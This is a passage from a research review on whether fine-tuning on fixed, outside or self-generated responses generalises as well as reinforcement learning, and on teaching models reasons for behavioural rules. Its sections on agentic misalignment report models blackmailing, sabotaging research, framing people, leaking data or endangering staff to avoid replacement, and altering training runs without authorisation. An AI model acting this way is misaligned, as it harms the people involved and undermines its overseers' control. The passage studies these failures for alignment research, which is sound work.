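Varied prompts made the model use the stated rule, and worked reasoning helped it with harder problems. Together they beat RL in every column.

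Lin and colleagues overstate the card game result when they say that varied prompts resolve the failures that Chu and colleagues reported. The last column shows the rule change from the original paper, where varied prompts alone raised Qwen's score only from 6% to 7% and Llama's from 0% to 6%. Numbers above 10 never appeared in training, so the model had to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read a new rule. Nearly all the improvement came from worked reasoning.

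Fixed prompts can't fully explain the gap between SFT and RL. The RL prompts seem to have had no added variety, yet after RL Qwen solved 55% to 76% of the puzzles on three tests with renamed moves. SFT with fixed prompts and worked reasoning reached 22% to 80% on the same tests. Some of RL's apparent advantage may therefore come from reasoning before answering.

The worked reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which the researchers had first trained on each task with RL. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and discarded the incorrect ones. The results are good evidence that training on a fixed set of another model's responses can generalise, but they don't show that developers can do without RL, because the model that generated the responses was itself trained with RL. The comparison with RL is also uneven, because Llama solved only 43% of the ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, which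 makes that run a weak baseline. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average score on the tests themselves.

Lin and colleagues also tested the idea that a model generalises better if it stays close to its starting point. They added a penalty to SFT, either for KL divergence from the original model or for changes to its weights. With the strongest penalty on the weights, Llama solved between 48% and 67% of the puzzles with renamed moves, compared with none before, but its success on ordinary puzzles fell from 92% to 77%. On the card game, the strongest KL penalty reduced Llama's ordinary score from 71% to 10% and raised its score under changed values to only 5% at best. The penalties preserved some ability to follow the prompt but lowered ordinary scores, a loss that training on varied prompts mostly avoided. The penalised models still trained on outside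 answers, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model's own responses would give a better trade-off.

### Training time, data quality and model strength

Researchers can also mistake a model that needs more training for one that can't generalise. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, point out that earlier comparisons often used short training runs, uneven data or weak models, and that Chu and colleagues trained without long worked reasoning. Ren and Wang's team trained several base models (models with pretraining only) on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers.

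After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly at mathematics but little at programming and science, and it had become worse at following instructions. This matches the usual account of SFT. The researchers then continued for eight passes. Scores on many of the other tests fell early, then recovered and eventually rose above the base model's, so stopping at the low point would have suggested that SFT doesn't generalise. By the end, the model's programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 44.1% to 63.3%, although it had trained only on mathematics. Its responses became much longer at first, as it followed unproductive lines of reasoning, and then shortened as its scores recovered.

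Repetition alone did not make the model rigid. With the same number of updates and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a GPQA-Diamond score of 59.9%, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Scores fell broadly only under the most aggressive schedule, which combined sixteen passes with a high learning rate that never declined.

The content of the examples mattered at least as much. The table shows Qwen3-14B-Base after training on four datasets, with scores in per cent.

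| Training data | Competition mathematics (AIME24) | Programming | GPQA-Diamond | Instruction-following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same, with only the final summary and answer | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, a lower-quality collection | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| The Countdown arithmetic game, with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

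Training on long solutions to one toy game improved the model's performance in programming and science more than training on short solutions to a wide range of mathematics problems did. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned procedures that are useful in any subject, such as checking a result or backtracking from a dead end. If so, fixed examples may generalise even when they cover few topics, provided the responses use varied procedures.

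The benefit also depended on the model. Qwen3-8B-Base gained 8.8 points on GPQA-Diamond but only 1.9 on programming. Weaker models gained little or became worse, sometimes even at mathematics, and tended to copy the length of the solutions without their useful habits. These comparisons are with the base models before fine-tuning, so they show that SFT can generalise but not that it does so as well as RL.

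### Matching the data given to SFT and RL

In most comparisons, RL samples several responses to each prompt while SFT uses one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked how much of RL's advantage would remain if SFT had as much data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning questions, including science, planning, Chinese examinations and flight booking. The base model averaged 33.8 out of 100, which rose to 43.8 after RL with GRPO.

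For SFT, the researchers used answers to the same mathematics problems from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and from the version of Qwen2.5-7B they had just trained with RL. They began with one correct answer per problem, or about 15,000 examples, and later expanded the datasets to about 138,000.

| Source of the SFT answers | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
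| The RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% from the RL-trained version, 10% from Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

The stronger model was the worse source of training answers, even though both sets of answers improved mathematics performance by about as much as RL did. In the smaller datasets, the best mixture took 70% of its answers from the RL-trained version and 30% from Qwen3-14B, and scored 40.1. An even split scored only 35.4, so the effect of mixing wasn't smooth.

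Hou and colleagues expanded the SFT datasets in stages, matching each to part of the data used in RL. During RL, the model had produced at least one correct answer to about 10,000 of the problems, and SFT on one answer to each of these generalised slightly better than SFT on the original, larger set. When the dataset matched the number of correct answers produced during RL, about 39,600, SFT generalised nearly as well as RL. When it matched all the answers, including about 98,600 wrong ones, SFT generalised as well as RL.

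Training on wrong answers didn't hurt, perhaps because most of their reasoning was sound. Two large models graded a sample of the wrong solutions, and one judged the intermediate steps mostly correct in 91% of cases and the other in 82%. Replacing about 10,000 wrong solutions with new correct ones made little difference, with a score of 43.4 compared with 43.7. Wrong examples might do more harm when the aim is to teach a behavioural rule. A mathematics solution with an error in its last line still demonstrates useful reasoning, whereas a response that reasons carefully and then diagnoses a rash demonstrates the behaviour the developers want to remove. The closest counterpart to a filtered loop is therefore the run on 39,600 correct answers, which ended slightly below RL.

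These results support both sides of the dispute. The source of the answers mattered, as supporters of training on a model's own responses would expect if such responses disturb the model less. Quantity mattered too, but the ninefold expansion added 5.0 points with answers from the RL-trained version and only 1.8 with answers from Qwen3-14B. A small share of outside answers also seemed to help, which favours variety over strict reliance on one model. The best SFT run used a fixed batch of answers, so matching RL on these tests didn't require fresh sampling throughout training.

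The experiment does not show why the source of the answers mattered. The RL-trained version is closely related to the model being fine-tuned, but RL may also have taught it better ways to solve problems. Training on correct answers from the original Qwen2.5-7B would have separated these explanations, but Hou and colleagues did not test this. As with the RL-generated data that Shenfeld and colleagues used, developers would still have to run RL to produce the training data.

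The size of the effects is less certain than the averages suggest. Two of the twelve tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for about 70% of the original gap between RL and SFT on answers from Qwen3-14B. That SFT model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing should give about 10%. A score so far below chance suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in a form the test could read. The published scores on the other ten tests average 37.5 for the base model, 44.7 for RL, 41.7 for SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, 43.2 for SFT on the RL-trained version's answers and 44.5 for the 70/30 mixture. On these ten tests, most of the gap had already closed with 15,000 examples.

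The claim that SFT can beat RL rests on a margin of 0.6 points. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4, so the margin is about one standard error of the difference. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, because the researchers ran each condition once. A repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base supports the view that SFT and RL perform about equally well. RL scored 42.5, and SFT on the best mixture, now half and half, scored 42.6. SFT scored 42.1 with answers from the RL-trained version alone and 39.7 with answers from Qwen3-14B alone.

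### Rare solution methods

Training on a larger dataset also takes more computation, so the improvement might have come from extra training instead of extra examples. To check, Hou and colleagues kept the amount of training roughly constant and reduced the number of distinct examples. Three passes over the 39,600 correct answers led to a lower general reasoning score than one pass over all 138,000. Scores also fell when they kept a half, a quarter or an eighth of the responses and repeated them to match the original amount of training.

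This seems to conflict with the finding by Ren and colleagues that eight passes over a small dataset beat one pass over a larger one. But both of their runs used about 20,000 training examples, counting repeats, while the budget in the other experiment was six or seven times larger. Repetition may help a model that has barely begun to learn from long solutions, and new examples may become more valuable later. Ren and colleagues also found that a larger dataset gave better results when the number of passes and updates stayed the same.

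Hou and colleagues think additional responses help because they include rare ways of solving problems. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, including completing the square and the pigeonhole principle. A few methods were very common, but many rarely appeared. The dataset from the RL-trained model covered 101 methods with one response per problem and 132 with eight. The responses generated during RL covered 137. Models trained on more responses used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, and answered more questions correctly with them.

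To test the explanation directly, they trained a model on solutions that contained only the common methods. On MMLU-Pro, this model used rare methods 455 times and reached correct answers with them 40 times, while a model trained on the full range used them 550 times and reached correct answers 108 times. This is good evidence that a model learns rare methods from rare examples, but weaker evidence that these methods explain the rise in general reasoning scores, because the counts cover only the two tests with suspiciously low scores and the comparison doesn't include overall accuracy.

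Hou and colleagues also give a theorem about a very small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models). Each question has K valid methods, one common in the SFT data and the rest rare. After RL, the model succeeds on new questions that require any of the methods. After SFT, it succeeds when the required methods each make up at least 1/log K of the data, but its success rate is at most one half when they each make up 1/K or less.

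The theorem fits the experiments only loosely. It concerns a method's share of the data, and drawing eight times as many responses from the same model doesn't change the expected shares, although it does make a rare method appear more times and so less likely to be missing altogether. The RL half of the result also depends on the small model starting with equal attention to every part of the question. No valid method is favoured at the start, and RL ends with all of them about equally likely. A pretrained model is already much more likely to use some methods than others. If RL preserved the original proportions among correct answers, as in the earlier derivation of the nearest distribution, the model's rare methods would stay rare.

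### Reproduction of post-training data

None of these experiments measures memorisation in the everyday sense of reciting from memory. Chu and colleagues define memorisation as generating near-exact copies of training examples, but they test whether a model fails when the rules change, which can happen without copying. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for the copies directly.

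They gave OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published training data, only the markers that open a user's turn in a chat, and the model wrote both a question and an answer. They did this a million times and compared each result with the 939,000 examples from the model's supervised fine-tuning. They found almost no copies when they compared the texts character by character, but at least ten times as many matches when they compared embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In one case the model reproduced an arithmetic question and its garbled explanation almost exactly but changed the incorrect multiple-choice options. Character matching gave this pair a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, while the embeddings gave 0.99.

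RL also left traces of the training data in Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with PPO. The model reproduced some of its training questions word for word, then reasoned its way to an answer. Many of the questions had become more probable than they were under the model it started from, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Barbero and colleagues found this surprising, because the RL objective rewards answers and doesn't directly train the model to predict questions. They don't explain the mechanism.

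Memorisation in this sense doesn't distinguish SFT from RL, and it doesn't rule out generalisation. When the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples, it scored 78.5% on a school mathematics test, compared with 73.8% after training on the original data. It did worse on harder mathematics (17.1% compared with 20.8%) and much worse at following instructions (50.3% compared with 66.2%).

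The measured amount of memorisation depends on the similarity threshold the researchers chose, and a model that has learned the general form of a textbook question could produce a close match without having stored any particular one. Some of the copying may also date from before fine-tuning, since examples were more likely to reappear if the earlier training data contained similar text. Even so, the RL result suggests that a model in the loop can memorise the prompts if developers keep reusing them, even though it writes new answers every round.

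### From reasoning tasks to behavioural rules

Most of these tests concern reasoning, where a program can check the answer and there are many ways to reach it. The results could be different for behavioural rules. In the card game and in Sokoban, the prompt stated the new rule, and the model only had to read and obey it. A developer who trains a model not to give a diagnosis will often leave that rule out of the prompt and rely on the model to recognise that it covers a child's cough as well as an adult's rash. The equivalent of varied prompts would be a dataset with rashes, coughs, letters to friends and questions from people who already have a diagnosis. The Sokoban results make it plausible that such a dataset would work better than a thousand questions about rashes, but they don't test it.

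The training recipe that improves reasoning may not be the best one for following instructions. Ren and colleagues compared the datasets on three base models, and in all three, training on only the final summaries and answers led to better instruction-following than training on the full reasoning. With InternLM2.5-20B-Base, training on the full reasoning reduced the score from 51.1% to 46.9%, while training on the short version raised it to 52.6%.

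Safety also declined. After training on long mathematical reasoning, the models complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after reasoning that the answer would be "for educational purposes". The decline was much smaller without the long reasoning. Because the training data contained only mathematics, this is a side effect of learning to reason. The result doesn't show whether varied examples of good behaviour would generalise as well as varied mathematics.

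## The case that the reasons in a response matter most

Developers who train a model to decline diagnoses see only what it does on their prompts, and many rules would produce the same behaviour on those prompts. Some researchers think this ambiguity explains why trained behaviour often fails to carry over to new situations. If they are correct, whether a response shows why the behaviour is right matters more than who wrote it.

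### Underspecified demonstrations

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Spec Midtraining* that demonstrations underspecify what a model should learn, especially when the lesson is a complex principle. Suppose a model is trained on a thousand responses that don't diagnose a rash. These fit both "never discuss skin" and "never name a condition that only an examination could establish" equally well. A model that learned the first rule would refuse to explain what eczema is, which the second rule allows, and might diagnose a child's cough, which the second rule forbids.

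A comparison with Bayesian reasoning makes the problem clearer. For a broad rule and a narrow one,

odds after training = odds before training × P(responses | broad rule) / P(responses | narrow rule)

A bare refusal is equally probable under both rules, so the ratio is 1 and even a thousand refusals don't change the odds. But if each response also explains why a written description can't replace an examination, and that explanation is 1.5 times as probable under the broad rule, ten independent responses multiply the broad rule's odds by about 58. If the narrow rule started out four times as likely, the broad rule is now about 14 times as likely. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally compute such odds, but the formula shows why more demonstrations of the same kind may not help. It also suggests that developers can put reasons into the responses, which changes the ratio,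 or teach the model the reasons beforehand, which changes the starting odds.

The argument applies to repeated fine-tuning as much as to fixed examples, because a judge that checks only behaviour leaves the model's mix of good and poor reasons unchanged.

### Reasons in Claude's training data

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with agentic misalignment in its Claude models. In the fictional test scenarios, a model working as an autonomous agent finds that its goals or continued operation are under threat, and could protect them by acting unethically. Anthropic's shorter account, *Teaching Claude why*, gives a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Claude Opus 4. The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 in three such "honeypots", where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It misbehaved in an average of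 22% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think that when the model acted as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

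The researchers first tried something close to one round of the loop. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling the test, sampled the model's responses, used a judge to discard those in which the model misbehaved, and fine-tuned on about 10,000 of the rest. Every training example showed an assistant resisting a temptation similar to those in the test, yet the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF training worked even less well.

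For the second attempt, they added instructions to the system prompt (text that precedes the conversation) while sampling, and removed them before training. This is context distillation combined with a filter. The most effective instructions told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and argue openly against unjust rules, but leave the final decision to people. Fine-tuning on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%. The model always declined to misbehave in both datasets, but it spent more of each response on ethics when sampled with the instructions. In one response sampled without them, a model that could have sabotaged a rival ship-repair system mostly analysed the repair job and its goals, then briefly ruled out sabotage. In one sampled with them, a model that had an incentive to alter performance records first considered its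 obligations, noted that the change would be falsification, and decided to object through proper channels.

The third dataset, "difficult advice", looked much less like the test. In it, the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much automated defences should be allowed to do without human approval. The model declines to pick a number, explains why the grid's operators should make that decision, and suggests automating only defences that are easy to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4 generated the data in six steps.

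1. Divide Claude's constitution into sections.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Review and improve the prompt.
5. Sample a response, with added instructions that encourage answers in line with the constitution.
6. Review the whole conversation with the relevant section of the constitution in view, and rewrite the response to fit it better.

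The table shows the misalignment rate after training on each dataset.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, responses filtered for behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, responses sampled with added instructions | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |
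| Difficult advice without step 4 | – | 2% |
| Difficult advice without step 6 | – | 19% |

The advice set matched a honeypot set 28 times its size. (The 1% figure follows from the statement that step 6 reduced the rate 19-fold, but elsewhere Kutasov and colleagues give the rate as zero.) The advice-trained model also did best overall on a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour, where training on honeypots had not helped. In this case, training on a small set of reasoned responses from ordinary conversations generalised to agentic scenarios.

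### Who wrote Claude's training responses

The responses in the first honeypot dataset were strictly the model's own. For the second, the model wrote responses under added instructions that were left out of training and testing, so they were less typical of its unaided output. Anthropic describes this dataset as the product of "rewriting", but the longer account describes sampling with added instructions, which would leave the text closer to the model's own. The advice responses were certainly rewritten. Sonnet 4 wrote these too, but with a section of the constitution to refer to.

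The drop from 15% to 3% therefore occurred while the writer and the visible behaviour stayed roughly the same. This is good evidence that a model's own correct responses aren't enough by themselves. It doesn't show that authorship is irrelevant, because no arm used equally well-reasoned responses from an unrelated model.

The developers also collected each dataset only once and fine-tuned on it, without sampling again from the improved model. The first result could partly reflect how little one round of filtering can change a model. If the model misbehaved on the training scenarios about as often as on the test, the judge accepted 78% of its responses, and the distribution of accepted responses differed from the model's own by only 0.25 nats. A round that cuts the misbehaviour rate from 22% to 15% removes about a third of the misbehaviour. Five rounds with the same proportional effect would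 cut the rate to 3%, the level that added instructions achieved in one round. *Teaching Claude Why* does not test whether further rounds would have the same proportional effect.

The ablations don't isolate the effect of reasons either. Step 5 already used instructions based on the constitution, yet without step 6 the advice data barely helped. The rewriting in step 6 could have improved the reasoning, but it could also have made responses longer, removed mistakes or corrected bad advice. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results after limiting the honeypot datasets to 8,000 transcripts each. This rules out the number of examples as the explanation for those datasets, but not the length or quality of the examples.

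The evaluations come from Anthropic, which trained the models, and all the scenarios are synthetic. Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test. But it trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on honeypots resembling the test, so their scores are weak evidence of generalisation. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran new simulations in which several later Claude models sometimes paused or altered an AI training run without authorisation, though they told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use. But the failures show that models with near-perfect results on the older test can still take other kinds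 of unauthorised action.

### Reciting and applying a constitution

Anthropic's developers also tried teaching the reasons before any demonstrations. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for Claude. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on synthetic documents about this constitution, written as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They then fine-tuned the models on a small set of ordinary chats so the models could hold a conversation. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the material targeted blackmail.

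A model could learn to recite such a document without acting on it. To check, Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models on factual questions about the constitution, open-ended questions about values, and the blackmail test. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less. The researchers conclude that the models had internalised the content to some extent.

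The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models differed mainly in how many documents they were trained on. More documents could improve recall and reduce blackmail separately, for instance if discussions of the constitution taught the facts and stories taught the behaviour. Other results in the same work also show a gap between recall and behaviour. RL improved factual recall without improving the open-ended scores. Models also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

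An interpretability team at Google DeepMind saw the same separation. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents describing Gemini's intended traits and on chats that displayed them. Their early document-trained models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After much revision of the data, training on documents improved behaviour on most of four safety tests that differed from the training data, and training on chats improved it on all four. The team didn't test a version with the reasons removed, so the results support the general method but don't show that the reasons caused the improvement. The researchers also recommend using the most capable models for critique and rewriting, which agrees with the finding about step 6.

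Developers usually follow this kind of training with RL, which might undo it. Kutasov and colleagues started RL from four versions of a small Claude model. One had only generic fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on the constitution documents, then one was trained on the same generic data, one on examples of harmless behaviour and one on answers to questions about Claude's values. The versions that behaved better before RL continued to behave better throughout it. But the RL tasks rewarded harmlessness, which makes this an easy test of persistence. RL on programming tasks with flawed scoring might reward dishonest shortcuts, and the researchers say their methods would not prevent a model from learning them.

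### Model spec midtraining

Li and colleagues tested the underspecification argument more directly. Their method, model spec midtraining, comes between pretraining and training on demonstrations, and trains the model on synthetic documents about its spec. In the odds formula, the documents change the starting odds but not the demonstrations.

In a small example, the researchers chose training conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a value for affordability, a liking for American culture, or no wider principle at all. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a base model, each on documents about a different spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.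 The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the other endorsed more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

Because the demonstrations were identical, their authorship, wording and length cannot explain the difference between the two models. The experiment clearly shows that explanations given beforehand can determine what a model infers from ambiguous behaviour. However, both explanations worked, so the method can teach a bad interpretation as well as a good one.

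The larger experiment used a version of the agentic misalignment test. The model handles a company's email, learns that the company may replace it, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning examples were single chat exchanges without tools.

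As a baseline, Li and colleagues used the supervised fine-tuning stage of deliberative alignment, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2024. This stage removes the spec from the prompt, then trains a model on responses that include written reasoning about the spec.

| Average misalignment rate | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative-alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
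| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The baseline's responses also contained reasons, yet Qwen2.5 still had a high rate of misalignment after training on them. Midtraining followed by fine-tuning on responses without reasoning also beat the baseline on both models. So reasons in the training responses were not always sufficient, and they weren't necessary once the model had been trained on the reasons elsewhere. However, the comparison was uneven, because the midtrained models had been trained on an additional 41 million tokens about a spec that dealt with self-preservation, the theme of the test.

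The main objection to midtraining comes from Li and colleagues' own scaling experiment. They kept the documents fixed and increased the fine-tuning set from 1,250 examples to 80,000. The midtrained models did better at every size, and matched models without midtraining using 10 to 60 times fewer examples. But on Qwen3-32B, with enough fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, both methods brought misalignment close to zero and the documents made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that midtraining might therefore add little when developers do a lot of later training on reasoning, and that finding out would require a harder test. They ran each condition in this experiment once.

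The convergence is weaker evidence against including reasons in responses, since the method that caught up used them. Even examples without reasoning improved with scale. On Qwen3-32B, they needed about 60 times as much data to match the midtrained model, which is close to the ratio between the largest and smallest datasets. Explanations may therefore mainly reduce the amount of data needed, rather than teach something that examples can't. This would matter most where developers can't foresee the situations a model will face, and so can't collect enough examples to cover them.

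Li and colleagues then tested three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many subrules until it was as long as the explained version. Both longer specs led to less misalignment than the plain rules, so detail helped as well as explanation. Explanations worked better against one specific failure, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with the plain rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. On Qwen3, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Because the two longer specs matched in length, this is some of the better evidence that the content of an explanation matters. A spec can also combine the two approaches, and OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a document with both background values and explicit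 rules.

Readers of *Model Spec Midtraining* raised a different worry, that a model that already recognises itself as an AI in training might read the documents as a description of what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that the method is normally used before a model has any such identity, but that the agentic tests used models that were already instruction-tuned. The low misalignment rates therefore don't show whether a model has adopted the values or displays them when it expects to be tested.

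### Reasons, rules and filler text

Toy experiments in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) complicate the case. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems only to put its final answer in a box, then checked whether it boxed its answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on plain examples, and 94.5% of the time when every training response began with a sentence stating that the assistant always boxes its final answer. The rate was 97.4% even when the training loss ignored the boxed answer itself, so the stated policy could teach the behaviour without direct practice.

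De la Fuente and Conmy then replaced the statement with a sentence unrelated to boxes, "This is one question from a larger set of problems." The rate was still 62.5%, so more than half of the improvement remained. Other filler sentences gave rates from 21.5% upwards. They have no explanation for this, but it means that a comparison between responses with and without reasons can show a large benefit that doesn't come from the content of the reasons. Experiments on Claude's training data would need a similar control, with extra text of the same length and quality but no ethical reasoning.

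The experiment is also only distantly related to the work on Claude. The added sentence states a rule without justifying it, and a model that has written that it boxes its answers tends to box them. In another test, the researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to give weight to animal suffering. Some responses justified a recommendation by the animals' welfare, while others made the same recommendation for ordinary practical reasons. This is a fairer control, because both versions contain reasoning. The model trained on welfare reasons expressed more concern for animals on new prompts. But the judge scored expressed concern, which the researchers had removed from the other responses. The result would be stronger if they had measured which actions the model recommended.

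Besides stated reasons, the choice of what to reward can influence how behaviour generalises. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which alignment scenarios made up 5% of the RL training data. When the reward on those conversations was for beneficial behaviour, the model improved significantly on 7 of 10 tests outside the training distribution. When the reward was for generic helpfulness, it improved on none. Both runs used the same prompts, so the reward made the difference. In the fine-tuning loop, the judge's criteria play the corresponding role. A judge that checks only whether a response avoids a diagnosis may teach the model less than one that also checks whether the response serves the patient, even if neither requires an explanation.

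A model's own explanations may also be too vague to guide it. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which uses RL to make a model's behaviour and its stated rules agree, reports that an untrained Llama model wrote vague rules, and that changing its behaviour to satisfy them pushed it towards generally good conduct instead of anything specific to each rule. The paper also suggests that the model may have satisfied its rules on training prompts without following them on new ones.

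### Whose reasons, and at what cost

The fine-tuning responses in the larger midtraining experiment came from Claude, not from the Qwen models that Li and colleagues trained. Responses from another model thus contributed to rule-following in new situations, as another model's worked reasoning did in the card game and Sokoban. Li and colleagues didn't report whether the training damaged other abilities, but de la Fuente and Conmy tested the released models on GPQA, the set of difficult science questions, and found that scores had fallen.

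They looked for the cause in their toy models by varying who wrote the reasons. They had either GPT-4.1 or Qwen3.5-4B, the model being trained, rewrite the same GPT-4.1 responses about animal welfare and self-preservation to make the reasons more explicit. GPT-4.1's versions taught both traits more strongly, but Qwen3.5-4B's own versions preserved more of its score on the science questions. Rewrites by Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the score, whereas those by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as Qwen3.5-4B's own. The writer's capability mattered less than how close its text was to what the trained model would produce. This fits the earlier argument about KL divergence. It also limits the claim that authorship doesn't matter, because the source of the text still affects how much a model forgets, though reasons may help it to generalise.

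Developers may be able to teach the behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy retrained Qwen3-32B on the Claude-written responses mixed with Qwen's own answers to generic questions. This recovered most of the lost science score and kept agentic misalignment low. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same generic questions didn't restore the score, which suggests that the benefit came from Qwen's own text rather than from variety. The generic answers contained nothing about the spec, so Qwen learned the behaviour from the Claude-written responses.

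The order of training also mattered. When the researchers added Qwen's own answers only after the alignment training, the science score recovered but the trained behaviour faded. They saw the same in the models released by Li and colleagues. During later fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated answers, the model without midtraining lost up to 88% of its improvement on the misalignment test, compared with 39% for the midtrained one. These figures come from one run each. They suggest that explanations in the earlier documents made the behaviour more durable, but not permanent. They also show that training a model on its own responses can weaken a rule if those responses are unrelated to it.

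## The case that repeated self-training adds little and narrows the model

Training a model on its own text may protect its abilities, but if the model writes all the responses, the only outside information comes from the rules and the judge. Sceptics conclude that this training can only make the model more likely to do what it could already do, and that further rounds leave it with fewer ways of doing it.

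### Information from the judge

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates the limits of self-training to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The theorem implies that processing can't add information about the world that the input lacked, so a model that both writes and judges its responses can't create knowledge it didn't have.

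A separate judge adds information, but only a little per response. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The average is 0.61 nats if 30% of responses pass and 0.06 if 99% pass, so the judge adds less as the model improves. The 100-token outside response in the earlier example had a loss of 69 nats, but most of that came from wording unrelated to the rule, so the comparison overstates the advantage of outside answers. Still, an outside answer can contain a fact or an argument that the model would never have produced. A judge that only filters responses can't supply one, though a judge that rewrites them or a constitution in the prompt can.

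### The effect of repeated selection

Let pₜ(y) be the probability of response y after t rounds, and w(y) the chance that the judge accepts it. If the model fits the accepted responses exactly, then

pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) · w(y) / (pass rate of the model after t rounds)

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form of this update, in which w can be any weight based on the judge's score. Applying the update t times makes pₜ(y) proportional to p₀(y) · w(y)ᵗ.

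A perfect yes-or-no judge always accepts or always rejects a given response, so w(y) is 1 or 0. Raising either number to a positive power doesn't change it, so a second round on the same prompts leaves the model exactly as it was after the first.

Most judges also have preferences among responses that follow the rule. Suppose half of a model's responses decline to diagnose in a warm style and half in a plain one. Both styles follow the rule, but the judge passes 60% of the warm responses and 50% of the plain ones. Each round then multiplies the odds of a warm response by 1.2 (0.6/0.5), so after ten rounds the odds are 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2 to 1.

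| Rounds | Warm style | Plain style | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 71% | 29% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 86% | 14% | 58.6% |
| 20 | 97% | 3% | 59.7% |

The pass rate rises by less than four points in ten rounds, so a developer who watched only that number would see slow progress and miss that the plain style was disappearing. Restarting each round from the original model doesn't help, because the model is still trained on responses that reflect the preference.

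The shift compounds over rounds if the judge's verdict on the same response varies between readings, or if the model can't learn what distinguishes accepted responses from rejected ones within a style. If verdicts never varied and the model fitted the accepted responses exactly, the split would move to 55 to 45 in the first round and stay there, because every remaining response would pass. Real judges and models probably fall between these cases.

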